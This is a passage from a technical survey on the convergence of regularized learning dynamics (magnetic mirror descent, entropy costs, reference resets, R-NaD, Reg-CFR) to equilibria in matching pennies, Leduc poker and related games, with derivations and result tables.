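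The next table shows MMD in matching pennies with $\alpha = \eta = 0.5$, the largest step size the theorem allows. The last column repeats the result for Hedge with the same step size and starting point.

| Step | Heads probability under MMD (player 1, player 2) | NashConv, MMD | NashConv, Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800, 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.468, 0.305 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.383, 0.549 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
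| 13 | 0.566, 0.532 | 0.19 | 1.06 |
| 18 | 0.488, 0.460 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

Under this theorem, greater accuracy can require many more steps. In the game with a payoff of 10, $\eta = 1$ permits a step size of 0.01, and reducing $K$ by a factor of 1,000 takes up to about 700 steps. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.1 cuts the error to a tenth, but the permitted step size falls to 0.001 and the same reduction in $K$ takes up to about 69,000 steps, roughly a hundred times as many. Larger steps may work in practice. Sokota and colleagues tested matrix games of up to 50 by 50 actions, taken from the board game Diplomacy, and found that MMD converged faster with steps beyond the theoretical limit.

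### MMD in Leduc poker

For sequential games, the theorem uses the sequence form of a policy, which stores the product $\rho_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$ for each information state and action. Expected payoffs are linear in these products, just as they are linear in the probabilities of a matrix game. MMD measures distance with the dilated entropy, which weights the entropy at each state by $\rho_i(s)$. With these two changes, Sokota and colleagues prove linear convergence to the quantal response equilibrium of the equivalent matrix game, whose actions are complete deterministic plans for the whole game. Without a reference policy, the divided penalty of Theorem 5.1 gives the same equilibrium, because the division removes the opponent's probabilities and leaves each player's own reach-weighted entropy.

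Their Leduc experiment with this version agreed with the theorem. Leduc was too large for the software that supplied exact solutions in Kuhn poker, so they measured how much the players could still gain in the regularized game. This amount shrank exponentially, and faster for larger $\eta$.

In reinforcement learning, it is more natural to apply the MMD update separately at each information state, with $q(s,a)$ as the payoff. Sokota and colleagues have no convergence proof for this version, but they found that it converged at every $\eta$ they tried in Kuhn poker, Leduc and two other small games. The error sometimes rose, but it fell roughly exponentially over long stretches.

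They also used the per-decision version to compare MMD with CFR. To approach an exact equilibrium, they either reduced $\eta$ during the run or let the magnet slowly follow the current policy. Across the four games, including Leduc, MMD's current policy did about as well as CFR or better, while CFR+ did best. They report that MMD needed fewer than 1,000 iterations in Leduc to reach an exploitability of about 0.08, compared with 200,000 for the method of Perolat and colleagues. These tabular runs with exact values are good evidence that the current policy can converge in Leduc, but the theorem covers neither the per-decision updates nor the changes in $\eta$ or the magnet.

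### Entropy in the payoff and entropy in the loss

Papers use "entropy cost" for two different things. Perolat and colleagues put the term in the payoff, so the value of an action includes the entropy terms that follow later in the game. An actor-critic usually has the term in its loss function instead. At each information state it maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a) + \eta\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)),$$

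where the critic estimates $q(s,a)$ from the game's own payoffs. The bonus then acts on each decision alone.

The difference shows up in a one-player game where the player can stop and receive 1, or continue to a second decision where both actions also give 1. With the bonus in the loss, stopping and continuing have the same value, so the player continues half the time. With plain entropy in the payoff, the second decision is worth $1 + \eta \log 2$, because the player receives the bonus for randomizing there. The player then continues two thirds of the time, whatever the value of $\eta$.

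In this example, a KL penalty from a uniform reference would return the answer to one half. This penalty differs from negative entropy by $\log |A|$ at each decision. In a matrix game, each player makes one decision per play, so the difference is a constant that doesn't change the solution. In a sequential game, the total difference depends on how many more decisions the player faces, so it can change the solution.

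When the entropy term is part of the payoff in a two-player game, each player also receives the negative of the opponent's entropy bonus (Theorem 5.2). This gives a player a reason to steer the game away from situations where the opponent will randomize a lot, even if the cards give no reason to do so. Adding the bonus to the loss instead does not create this incentive.

Sokota and colleagues therefore distinguish two regularized equilibria. If the bonus applies only at each decision, a policy that has stopped changing is an agent quantal response equilibrium, which treats each of a player's decisions as if a separate agent made it. If the payoff includes the zero-sum term, the policy is what they call a MiniMaxEnt equilibrium. In their experiments, per-decision MMD converged in both cases.

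| Where the entropy acts | Do earlier decisions take later entropy into account? | What the theorems cover |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, in the payoff or the update | There are no later decisions | Continuous time, and discrete steps with MMD |
| Sequential game, penalty divided by $B_{-i}(s)$, or dilated entropy | Yes | Continuous time (Theorem 5.1), and discrete steps with MMD in sequence form |
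| Sequential game, undivided payoff term | Yes, for both players | Continuous time only (Theorem 5.2) |
| Sequential game, bonus at each decision alone | No | Neither paper has a convergence theorem |

In matrix games, adding the entropy to the payoff gives the same sequence of policies as adding it to the update, once the step size is adjusted. Sokota and colleagues show that MMD is identical to ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game with a step size of $\alpha/(1+\alpha\eta)$.

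This makes it easy to apply a guarantee to sequential games where it does not hold. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains neural networks, notes that one method changes the reward while the other constrains the policy update, and that a fixed uniform magnet amounts to an entropy bonus. It then says that MMD with such a magnet converges to a quantal response equilibrium. The proof applies to exact updates in matrix games or in sequence form, whereas *NashDreamer* uses an approximate, clipped update at each decision. Kubicek and colleagues state that their own bounds and the earlier theorems concern matrix-game and sequence-form policies, though they cite a newer proof that extends convergence to policies defined separately at each decision.

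A softmax actor-critic differs from these methods even in a matrix game. With an entropy bonus in its loss, one gradient step changes the logit of action $a$ in proportion to

$$\pi(a) \Big[ A(a) - \eta\,\big(\log \pi(a) + H(\pi)\big) \Big].$$

The bracket drives $\log \pi(a)$ in the continuous-time proof with a uniform reference, and it is zero for every action at the regularized equilibrium, so the actor-critic can also come to rest there. But the factor $\pi(a)$, which Neural Replicator Dynamics removes, slows the correction of rarely played actions, and the proof that $K$ always shrinks does not apply to the resulting path.

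## Did the entropy cost cause the convergence seen in Leduc poker in 2018?

The entropy cost is the most likely explanation, but nobody appears to have tested it by running the same learners without one. In Srinivasan and colleagues' Leduc experiment, the current policy of neural actor-critics ended up about as close to equilibrium as the average policy of NFSP. No theorem predicted this, before or after the correction to their proofs. The learners had an entropy cost of 0.1, which Perolat and colleagues later proposed as the cause. The learners' step size also shrank to zero, and the published results do not separate its effect from that of the entropy cost.

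### The experiment

The team trained actor-critics with the QPG, RPG and RMPG updates alongside two baselines, NFSP and advantage actor-critic (A2C). A2C is a standard method whose critic estimates how good a situation is, but not each action. Every actor and critic in the QPG, RPG and RMPG learners was a network with two hidden layers of 128 units.

The result of a single hand depends heavily on luck, so the team updated the critic many times for each update of the actor. They tried 16 to 512 critic updates and batches of 4 to 32, and 128 updates with batches of 4 worked best in every game. But a good critic cannot explain the convergence, because in matching pennies the current policy cycles even when the learner knows the exact value of each action.

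In two-player Leduc, NFSP improved faster at first and the actor-critics caught up later. QPG, RPG and RMPG all converged much faster than A2C, but RMPG seemed to level off. The paper shows the levels they reached only as curves. The results had a standard deviation of 0.02 across five random seeds.

The plot fairly compares the actor-critics' current policy with NFSP's average policy, because those are the policies each method would use. But it has no curve for the actor-critics' own average policy, so a reader cannot tell whether their current policy had come to perform as well as their average policy, as it would if the cycling had stopped.

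Srinivasan and colleagues also played the learners against a fixed opponent, the average policy of CFR after 500 iterations. QPG and RPG scored higher than A2C and eventually passed NFSP. These scores are weak evidence of convergence, because a policy far from equilibrium can still score well. Against an exact equilibrium policy, a player loses nothing by cycling among actions that are all best responses to it.

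Four settings could have affected whether the current policy settled:

- **Entropy cost.** The team tried values between 0 and 0.2 and found 0.1 best in every game.
- **Reward scale.** They normalized rewards with a running mean and standard deviation, so the 0.1 is not in chips.
- **Step size.** They reduced the actor's step size to zero over 20 million steps. The best learning rate in their search was 0.01.
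- **Temperature.** They lowered a temperature in the softmax from 1 to 0 over a million steps, so that the learners would explore enough of the game.

The paper's description of the temperature cannot be taken literally. At temperature zero, a softmax always plays the action with the highest logit. The paper also mentions an inverse temperature, but at an inverse temperature of zero, a softmax plays uniformly at random. Neither policy is close to equilibrium in Leduc. Presumably the learners had some extra randomness that faded out early in the run.

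### The conjecture of 2020

Perolat and colleagues write that the convergence "may have been the result of high regularization", and point to the entropy cost of 0.1. They support this with the proof that a permanent entropy term damps cycling and with experiments on a different learner, but they did not rerun the 2018 learners.

That learner used NeuRD, the update without the factor $\pi(a)$. In one set of Leduc runs, the entropy weight $\eta$ started at 1 and decayed exponentially towards a target between 0 and 1. A target of 0.05 gave the best result, a NashConv of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for NFSP. The learner could diverge when $\eta$ was low.

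| Setting | Actor-critics, 2018 | NeuRD with decaying $\eta$, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Two of 128 units | Two of 128 units |
| Place of the entropy term | Loss | Payoff |
| Entropy weight | 0.1 | From 1 down to a target |
| Unit of the weight | Normalized reward | Apparently chips |
| Actor's step size | Reduced to 0 | From 0.01 down to 0.00001 |

The 2020 runs are the best neural-network evidence for the conjecture in Leduc. They used the same step-size schedule but different values of $\eta$, so when a run with low $\eta$ diverged, shrinking the steps had not been enough to prevent divergence.

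Noisy estimates, rather than cycling, might still have caused the divergence. To correct for exploration, the learner divides part of its estimate by the probability of the action it sampled. With 10% exploration and three legal actions, this probability can be as low as 1/30, which multiplies any error in that part by 30. Unlikely moves earlier in the hand multiply the error further. The entropy cost keeps probabilities away from zero, so it reduces this noise as well as the cycling.

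The runs with a target of zero had another form of regularization. NeuRD stops pushing a logit once it passes a threshold, which Perolat and colleagues set to 2. If all logits stay between −2 and 2, a player with two actions never chooses either action more than 98.2% of the time.

### Entropy and step size in matching pennies

Matching pennies is small enough to work out the separate effects of the entropy cost and the shrinking step size. Its payoffs in equilibrium have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an entropy weight of 0.1 is comparable to the same weight with normalized rewards.

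Let $z_i$ be player $i$'s logit for heads minus the logit for tails. Both are zero at equilibrium. Suppose both players use QPG with exact payoffs and an entropy bonus in the loss, as in 2018 but without networks or sampling. Close to equilibrium, an update with step size $\alpha$ is approximately

$$z_1 \leftarrow z_1 + \frac{\alpha}{2}(z_2 - \eta z_1), \qquad z_2 \leftarrow z_2 - \frac{\alpha}{2}(z_1 + \eta z_2).$$

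Squaring and adding shows that each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, by

$$\left(1 - \frac{\alpha\eta}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{4}.$$

Without entropy this factor is above 1 for every step size, so the players spiral outwards. With $\eta = 0.1$ it is below 1 for any step size up to about 0.4. The table gives the distance from equilibrium after 1,000 updates, as a multiple of a small starting distance.

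| | Step size fixed at 0.1 | Step size falling steadily from 0.1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy cost | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Entropy cost of 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Here the entropy cost produces the convergence. Without it, the players finish farther from equilibrium than they started, although shrinking the steps reduces how far they move away. Shrinking steps would also help when hands are sampled, which this calculation leaves out. A learner with a fixed step size keeps reacting to luck and fluctuates around its resting point, while shrinking steps let it settle. The 2018 learners may have needed both the entropy cost to move them toward equilibrium and the shrinking steps to reduce the noise.

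A shrinking step size also makes any curve look flat by the end of a run. If the step size falls linearly to zero, the last tenth of the run contributes only 1% of the sum of the step sizes, so a policy that was still circling would hardly move in that time.

Freezing would not make NashConv low, though. Players who stopped anywhere on the closed curve worked out earlier for matching pennies would have a NashConv of at least 0.60. The small spread across the five seeds is also easier to explain if the runs were approaching a common resting point, although runs that start alike and follow similar paths could finish at similar levels without one.

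The calculation does not transfer directly to Leduc because Leduc has no interior equilibrium. A learner without an entropy cost might get part of the way toward equilibrium by abandoning bad actions. How far it would get is unknown, so it is also unknown how much of the improvement could be due to the entropy cost.

### RMPG's plateau

The levelling off of RMPG may be a side effect of the entropy cost. Consider a decision with two actions whose values differ by $D$, and let $x$ be the probability of the worse action. With an entropy bonus in the loss, QPG comes to rest where

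$$\log\frac{1-x}{x} = \frac{D}{\eta}.$$

RMPG counts negative advantages as zero, so only the better action contributes. Its advantage is $xD$, which shrinks as the worse action becomes rare. RMPG therefore comes to rest where

$$\log\frac{1-x}{x} = \frac{xD}{\eta}.$$

When two actions differ in value by $D = 2$ and the entropy cost is $\eta = 0.1$, QPG plays the worse action about twice in a billion decisions, while RMPG plays it 11% of the time. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.01 reduces RMPG's rate to 2%. If RMPG ran with the same entropy cost as the other learners in the 2018 experiments, it would have kept making clear mistakes, and its NashConv would have stopped falling. Srinivasan and colleagues do not discuss the cause of the plateau. A run with a smaller entropy cost would test this explanation.

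### What the choice of 0.1 shows

The search settled on an entropy cost of 0.1 rather than zero, which fits the conjecture, but the team did not publish results for the other values. If a learner with no entropy cost did almost as well, the entropy cost was not the main cause of the convergence.

The entropy cost could also have helped by keeping every action in use, apart from any effect on cycling. The critic learns about an action only when the learner plays it. If the policy almost never raises with a certain hand, the critic gets almost no data on raising, and the factor $\pi(a)$ slows the actor's correction even if the critic correctly estimates that raising is good. For this reason, entropy costs are common in single-player reinforcement learning, where there is no opponent to cycle with. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the entropy cost as standard practice and do not connect it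 with convergence.

The size of the entropy cost is also uncertain, because the paper does not give $\sigma$, the standard deviation used to normalize rewards. A weight of 0.1 corresponds to $0.1\sigma$ chips. If $\sigma$ was 4 chips, for example, the weight was 0.4 chips, eight times the target in the best run of 2020, and "high regularization" would be a fair description.

The weight of the entropy cost, measured in chips, probably also fell during training. The penalty of −14 for illegal moves must have made rewards vary widely at first. As the learners stopped making illegal moves, $\sigma$ would have fallen, and so would the weight, $0.1\sigma$. The team may have unintentionally run a mild version of the decaying schedule that Perolat and colleagues later used.

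A large entropy weight reduces accuracy. The earlier bound on NashConv in Leduc, about $6.4\eta$ with $\eta$ in chips, also holds for a policy that has stopped changing when the entropy bonus is in the loss. For the 2018 learners, this bound is $0.64\sigma$. If entropy stopped the cycling, the policy was probably approaching a regularized equilibrium, and longer training at the same weight would not have removed the remaining error.

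Perolat and colleagues' proofs do not cover an entropy bonus in the loss, but this is more a gap in the theory than evidence against the conjecture. Magnetic mirror descent converged in tabular Leduc with such a bonus, though it lacks the factor $\pi(a)$.

### Later runs in Leduc

Two later sets of experiments used the same updates in Leduc, but neither isolates the effect of entropy. In the *OpenSpiel* guide, Lanctot and colleagues plot new runs of QPG, RPG, RMPG, A2C and NFSP. Their policy-gradient learners assign zero probability to illegal actions, so they play ordinary Leduc, without the −14 penalty. Each curve averages the five best combinations of seed and settings. The best single run reached the value of about 0.2 mentioned earlier. The guide does not give the entropy weights or compare runs with and without entropy.

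Hennes and colleagues came closer. They compared NeuRD with softmax policy gradient, which they identify with the QPG of 2018, and varied the entropy weight for both. They trained 40 networks for each method and measured the current policy. They report a single actor learning rate of 0.002 and don't mention reducing it. Policy gradient was more sensitive to the entropy weight than NeuRD, so entropy clearly mattered to the policy gradient update in Leduc.

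However, Hennes and colleagues reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 iterations, so that good moves became bad ones. They measured sensitivity by the average NashConv over the whole run, including the recovery after each reversal. A policy with more entropy recovers faster because it still plays the actions that have become good. This faster recovery alone could explain the sensitivity, even if entropy had no effect on where the policy settles when the rewards stay fixed. They also put the entropy term into the action values instead of the loss.

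*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, the largest comparison of policy-gradient methods so far, tests them in five games bigger than Leduc, but not in Leduc itself.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Leduc is small enough for a direct test, which would train the 2018 learners with several entropy weights, including zero, once each with a fixed step size and once with a shrinking one. Dividing rewards by a constant instead of a running standard deviation would keep the entropy weight constant when measured in chips. The next table shows what each explanation predicts for the NashConv of the current policy.

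| Explanation | No entropy, fixed steps | No entropy, shrinking steps | Entropy, fixed steps | Entropy, shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy cost | Stays high | Stays high | Falls | Falls |
| Shrinking step size | Stays high | Falls | Stays high | Falls |
| Both needed | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Neither needed in Leduc | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The original experiment matches only the last column, where all four explanations predict the same result. The fixed-step runs would need several step sizes, because too large a step can prevent convergence at any entropy weight.

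Each run should plot the average policy next to the current one. This is easy in Leduc, because the researcher can read the network's probabilities at all 936 information states after each update and add them, with the correct reach weights, to a table. If the average keeps improving while the current policy does not, the learner is cycling. If both stay poor, the networks or the critic are more likely to be the cause.

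A further set of runs could test whether the entropy bonus helped by damping cycles or by improving exploration. These runs would drop the bonus and have the learners explore at random during training, with a correction so that exploration does not change the policy they aim for. If these runs converged as well as those with the bonus, the benefit of entropy in 2018 came from better training data from exploration.

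The last measurement is the distance to the regularized equilibrium, which would reveal whether a policy has converged or merely frozen. When the bonus is in the loss, a policy at rest satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \frac{q(s,a) - q(s,b)}{\eta}$$

for every pair of legal actions $a$ and $b$ at every state that play can reach. The researcher can calculate the exact values $q$ from the two current policies and check this equation state by state. A policy that stopped only because its step size ran out would generally fail the check, even if its NashConv curve were perfectly flat.

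## Can the current policy reach the exact equilibrium instead of a regularized one?

It can, at least when a table stores the policy and the payoffs are exact. One method is to shrink the entropy weight $\eta$ during the run. Another is to keep $\eta$ large and repeatedly reset the reference policy to the latest solution, which removes the bias without weakening the damping. Perolat and colleagues proved that resets lead to an exact equilibrium, but only for games where every equilibrium is interior, which excludes Kuhn and Leduc poker. Later proofs drop this condition. The neural programs that use resets, including the Stratego player DeepNash, only approximate the procedure in these theorems.

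### Shrinking the weight

The bias disappears as $\eta$ goes to zero, but convergence slows down. Under the step-size limit for magnetic mirror descent (MMD), dividing $\eta$ by ten can require a hundred times as many steps. Lowering $\eta$ gradually gives each stage a good starting point, but the last stage is still the slowest.

Sampling adds a second difficulty. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nash Policy Gradient* that noise can overwhelm a weak regularizer and bring back cycling or divergence. A rough calculation supports them. If a learner has step size $\alpha$, regularization strength $\eta$ and payoff estimates with variance $\sigma^2$, its logits fluctuate around their resting point with variance of about $\alpha\sigma^2/(2\eta)$. Cutting $\eta$ to a tenth makes this variance ten times as large unless the step size shrinks too.

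Convergence can still be proved when the regularization changes during a run. Liu and colleagues studied Reg-DOMD, a form of mirror descent with adaptive regularization for sequential games. They proved that the NashConv of its current policy falls in proportion to $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors, even when the game has many equilibria. However, Reg-DOMD also predicts the next payoff, which stabilizes play on its own.

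### Resetting the reference policy

The procedure starts from a uniform reference policy $\mu^0$. The players solve the game that penalizes deviations from $\mu^0$, and the solution $\mu^1$ becomes the next reference. Solving the game with reference $\mu^1$ gives $\mu^2$, and so on. If a solution equals its own reference, the penalty and its slope are both zero there. No player can then gain by deviating in the original game, so the policy is an exact equilibrium.

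The proof that Perolat and colleagues give for sequential games has a short version for matrix games. At the solution $\mu^k$, every action satisfies

$$u_i(a, \mu_{-i}^k) = \eta \log \frac{\mu_i^k(a)}{\mu_i^{k-1}(a)} + c_i.$$

Let $\pi^*$ be any equilibrium of the original game. Multiply both sides by $\pi_i^*(a) - \mu_i^k(a)$ and add over actions and players. The left side becomes $\sum_i u_i(\pi_i^*, \mu_{-i}^k)$. This is at least zero, because each equilibrium policy guarantees its player the value of the game and the two values cancel. The right side is $\eta$ times a combination of KL divergences. With $K^k = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^*, \mu_i^k)$, the result is

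$$K^k \le K^{k-1} - \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\mu_i^k, \mu_i^{k-1}).$$

Each reset therefore brings the reference closer to every equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new reference and the old one. For sequential games, Perolat and colleagues use the reach-weighted divergence and the divided penalty of their Theorem 5.1.

The next table shows the results of the procedure with $\eta = 1$ on the earlier matrix game with a payoff of 10, where both players choose their first action with probability 0.846 in equilibrium.

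| Games solved | Row player's first action | Column player's first action | $K$ | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.528 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.092 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.025 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.874 | 0.008 | 0.421 |
| 4 | 0.869 | 0.839 | 0.002 | 0.329 |
| 5 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 0.0006 | 0.168 |
| 6 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.0002 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.846 | below 0.000001 | 0.006 |

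$K$ falls every time, but NashConv more than doubles between the second and third solutions. The row player goes from playing the first action slightly too rarely to playing it too often, and an opponent gains 11 for each unit of excess probability but only 2 for each unit of shortfall. NashConv can therefore occasionally rise after a reset even when the method is working.

Ten resets at $\eta = 1$ give about the same accuracy as a single fixed game with a uniform reference at $\eta = 0.01$. At the largest step sizes its theorem allows, MMD needs up to about 700 steps per game to reduce the distance a thousandfold, or 7,000 steps for all ten games. The same reduction in the single fixed game can take about 7 million steps.

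A reset moves the policies toward the equilibrium because each player responds to the opponent's new policy, whereas Hedge responds to the old one and overshoots. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, a Hedge step of size $\alpha$ multiplies $K$ by about $1 + \alpha^2$, while a reset with $\eta = 1/\alpha$ divides it by the same factor. A very large $\eta$ makes each regularized game easy to solve, but each reset then removes less of $K$. In the game above, a reset near the equilibrium removes 74% of $K$ at $\eta = 1$ and less than 3% at $\eta = 10$.

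### The assumption about interior equilibria

The distance $K$ could keep falling and still level off above zero. Perolat and colleagues rule this out by contradiction, showing that the solution depends continuously on the reference and that every reference that is not an equilibrium leads to a strict improvement. If $K$ levelled off above zero, all later references would lie in a closed, bounded region without equilibria. The improvement would have a positive minimum in that region, so enough resets would push $K$ below its supposed limit.

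This argument works only if the reference policies stay away from zero probabilities, where the logarithm in the penalty is infinite. They do when the equilibrium is interior, because $K$ would also become infinite if any of their probabilities approached zero. In Leduc, every equilibrium leaves some actions unused, so the references have to approach zero probabilities. Perolat and colleagues conjecture that the theorem still holds in such games.

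Yu and colleagues state a theorem for two-player zero-sum games that requires neither a unique equilibrium nor an interior one. It assumes that every iterate gives each action a positive probability, which the KL penalty ensures. The theorem treats a sequential game as a matrix of complete plans, so it covers Leduc in principle, but nobody could run the procedure on a matrix with more than 10<sup>140</sup> rows. The paper proves continuity only for references with positive probabilities, so the limit needs particular care in a game like Leduc, where some probabilities may go to zero.

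Replacing the KL divergence with squared Euclidean distance avoids the problem because its slope stays finite at zero. The resets then become the proximal point algorithm. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar proved in 1976 that this algorithm converges in a setting that includes all two-player zero-sum games in sequence form. All of these results assume that the players solve each regularized game exactly, or nearly so.

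Perolat and colleagues tested resets in Leduc with neural networks, at values of $\eta$ from 0 to 1. Every 75,000 steps, the current network became the new reference, whether or not it had solved the current game. The new penalty gradually replaced the old one over the first half of each period. A full run of 4 million steps allowed 53 resets. They report convergence even at very high $\eta$, which makes the method less sensitive to this setting than decaying $\eta$. But they show the results only as curves, and their best reported NashConv, 0.10, came from a run with decaying $\eta$.

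### Regularized Nash Dynamics and Stratego

DeepMind developed the resets into Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which repeatedly adds the penalty to the rewards, trains until play has roughly settled, and makes the resulting policy the new reference. In 2022, DeepMind used R-NaD to train DeepNash to play Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert players on the online platform Gravon, which placed it among the top three players in the site's history.

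A later program has surpassed DeepNash at Stratego. *NashDreamer* describes DeepNash's play as human-level and MMD's, in 2025 work by Sokota and colleagues, as superhuman.

We can't tell from either result how close the programs are to equilibrium, because nobody can compute an exact best response in a game as large as Stratego. The stronger program uses MMD, which has the weaker guarantee because its main theorem covers only convergence to a regularized equilibrium. So among the best Stratego programs, a proof of convergence to the exact equilibrium has not decided which program is stronger.

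### CFR on regularized games

Tabular methods can follow the theory more closely. In Reg-CFR, Liu and colleagues add a regularizer to the payoffs and run CFR, replacing regret matching with a variant of mirror descent at each information state. They study it in the original game and in a perturbed game, where players must choose every action with at least a small probability $\gamma$.

| Game | Guarantee for a single policy | Guarantee for the average policy |
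|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | Current policy converges, with no rate | $1/T$ |
| Original | Best iterate converges at $1/T^{1/4}$ | $1/T^{3/4}$ |

The perturbation helps because an action probability in sequence form is a ratio of two reach probabilities. If a player almost never plays towards a state, a tiny change in the sequence form can completely change the policy there, which also changes counterfactual values earlier in the game. The perturbation prevents this by imposing a minimum probability. The guarantee for the original game is weak because halving the bound takes 16 times as many iterations, and the theorem does not identify which policy meets the bound.

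*Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Games* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines the perturbation with resets. Its algorithm, RTCFR+, solves each regularized game with CFR+, a variant of CFR that sets negative regret totals to zero after every iteration. The penalty is the squared Euclidean distance from the reference. Every 100 iterations, RTCFR+ halves $\gamma$ and makes the current policy the new reference.

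The current policy of CFR+ provably converges to the equilibrium of any one of these perturbed, regularized games. The proof bounds the sum of the squared distances from that equilibrium over all iterations, so the distances must shrink to zero. But the bound is far too large to predict how long this takes. It grows with $\gamma^{-2H}$, where $H$ is the largest number of actions in one play of the game. Leduc has $H = 8$, and the experiments start with $\gamma = 10^{-10}$, which makes this factor $10^{160}$.

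The theorem holds for any starting regrets, so RTCFR+ can keep its regret totals when the reference changes. In practice, the algorithm never converged when the totals were set back to zero at each change. The paper relies on others' work for convergence across the whole sequence of games, and it doesn't analyse what happens when 100 iterations solve a game only approximately.

In Leduc, each algorithm ran for 20,000 iterations. Measured by the exploitability of the current policy, RTCFR+ converged faster than CFR+, Reg-CFR and R-NaD. The comparison with R-NaD is weak evidence, though, because R-NaD ran with almost no regularization. Its regularization weight was $10^{-5}$, its step size was 0.1, and it ran for 1,000 iterations per reference. Over the resulting 100 units of time, the damping removes less than 1% of the distance.

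A comparison with average policies is more informative, because CFR's guarantee covers the average policy. In *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, the published version of the work, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that RTCFR+ performs no worse than CFR methods that output the average. They say it is the first algorithm to do so among those whose guarantee covers the current policy.

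### Resets with policy gradients

Yu and colleagues based a neural method, Nash Policy Gradient, on their theorem. It adds a KL penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. After a fixed number of updates, the current network becomes the new reference for this penalty.

They trained it in Leduc for 50,000 steps, with four runs at each weight $\eta$. The mean exploitability was 0.0075 at $\eta = 0.1$, 0.0028 at $\eta = 0.2$ and 0.0029 at $\eta = 0.4$. Doubling $\eta$ from 0.2 to 0.4 made almost no difference, as expected if resets remove the bias. Even if these figures have to be doubled to give NashConv, the results are still far below the 0.10 from 2020.

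But Yu and colleagues measured exploitability by training another PPO learner to beat the policy, although Leduc is small enough for an exact calculation. A trained opponent can miss weaknesses, so the true values may be higher. In the board game Battleship, the same method gave an exploitability close to −1. Exploitability can't be negative, so the trained opponent must have played far worse than the best possible response. The spread between the Leduc runs was also about as large as the means.

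Nash Policy Gradient differs from the theorem in that it applies the penalty separately at each decision and gives more weight to states that arise more often, so the penalty depends partly on the opponent's policy. It also learns from sampled games and changes the reference on a schedule, without checking that it has solved the current game. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations still need theoretical justification.

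### A reference that moves all the time

Maidment and colleagues replace the sudden resets with gradual updates in *EMAgnet* (2026). Their method, PPO-EMAg, uses a second network as the magnet, which starts as a copy of the policy network. After each round of training, the magnet's weights move a small part of the way towards the current policy's weights. A KL penalty keeps the current policy close to the magnet.

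The method made no significant difference compared with a uniform reference in a biased rock-paper-scissors. In every other game, either the current policy or the magnet had significantly lower exploitability than all the alternatives. This is weaker than a result for the current policy alone, because the method had two chances to beat the alternatives. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO-EMAg and PPO with a uniform reference as its two basic learners.

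A calculation for matrix games suggests why a moving reference can work. Suppose time is continuous, payoffs are exact, the policy follows the regularized replicator dynamics, and $\log \mu_i(a)$ moves towards $\log \pi_i(a)$ at speed $\lambda$. Averaging weights has exactly this effect when the weights are a table of logits. Define

$$V = \sum_i \left[ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^*, \pi_i) + \frac{\eta}{\lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^*, \mu_i) \right].$$

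Differentiating and using the zero-sum property gives

$$\dot V \le -\eta \sum_i \Big[ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \mu_i) + \mathrm{KL}(\mu_i, \pi_i) \Big].$$

$V$ therefore falls whenever the policy and the reference differ. If the game has an interior equilibrium, play can settle only where the two stay equal. The penalty is zero there, so the policy is an exact equilibrium. The calculation does not cover discrete steps, sampling or deep networks. In a deep network, averaging the weights does not average the logits.

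*NashDreamer* says that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while MMD has guarantees only for a quantal response equilibrium. This is accurate for MMD with a fixed weight and a fixed magnet. Sokota and colleagues give no theorem for the runs in which they shrank $\eta$ or let the magnet follow the policy, but Yu and colleagues' theorem applies when MMD solves each regularized game before the magnet moves. The guarantee for R-NaD is also narrower than this comparison suggests, because the proof by Perolat and colleagues does not cover Leduc.

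Neither R-NaD nor MMD was consistently better in the experiments in *NashDreamer*. The program learns a simulation of the game and trains in it with either method, but the paper also tests both without the simulation. In those tests, MMD converged faster than R-NaD in small games. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, R-NaD reached an estimated NashConv of 0.36, against 0.73 for MMD. In Battleship, MMD did slightly better, at 1.02 against 1.16, but the difference was within the spread between runs.

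In Leduc, training inside the learned simulation made R-NaD worse at the default settings, because the simulation did not distinguish between different deals of private cards. Even with adjusted settings, the simulation sometimes dealt the same card to both players.

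## Do updates that predict the next payoff make the current policy converge?

In matrix games and tabular sequential games with exact payoffs, updates that predict the next payoff make the current policy converge to an equilibrium of the original game, without needing an entropy term. The speed of convergence depends on whether the method gives less weight to older payoffs. Methods that give every past payoff full weight can be arbitrarily slow, even when each player has only two actions.

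### Plain and optimistic steps

An optimistic player acts as if the latest payoff will repeat in the next round. It adds up all payoffs so far and counts the latest one twice, with the extra copy as its forecast. After the next round, it removes that copy and counts the new payoff twice, so each update adds twice the latest payoff minus the previous one to the total.

The standard illustration is the function $f(x,y) = xy$. One player chooses any number $x$ to make $f$ small, and the other chooses any number $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. With step size $\alpha$, plain gradient steps are

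$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \alpha\, x_t,$$

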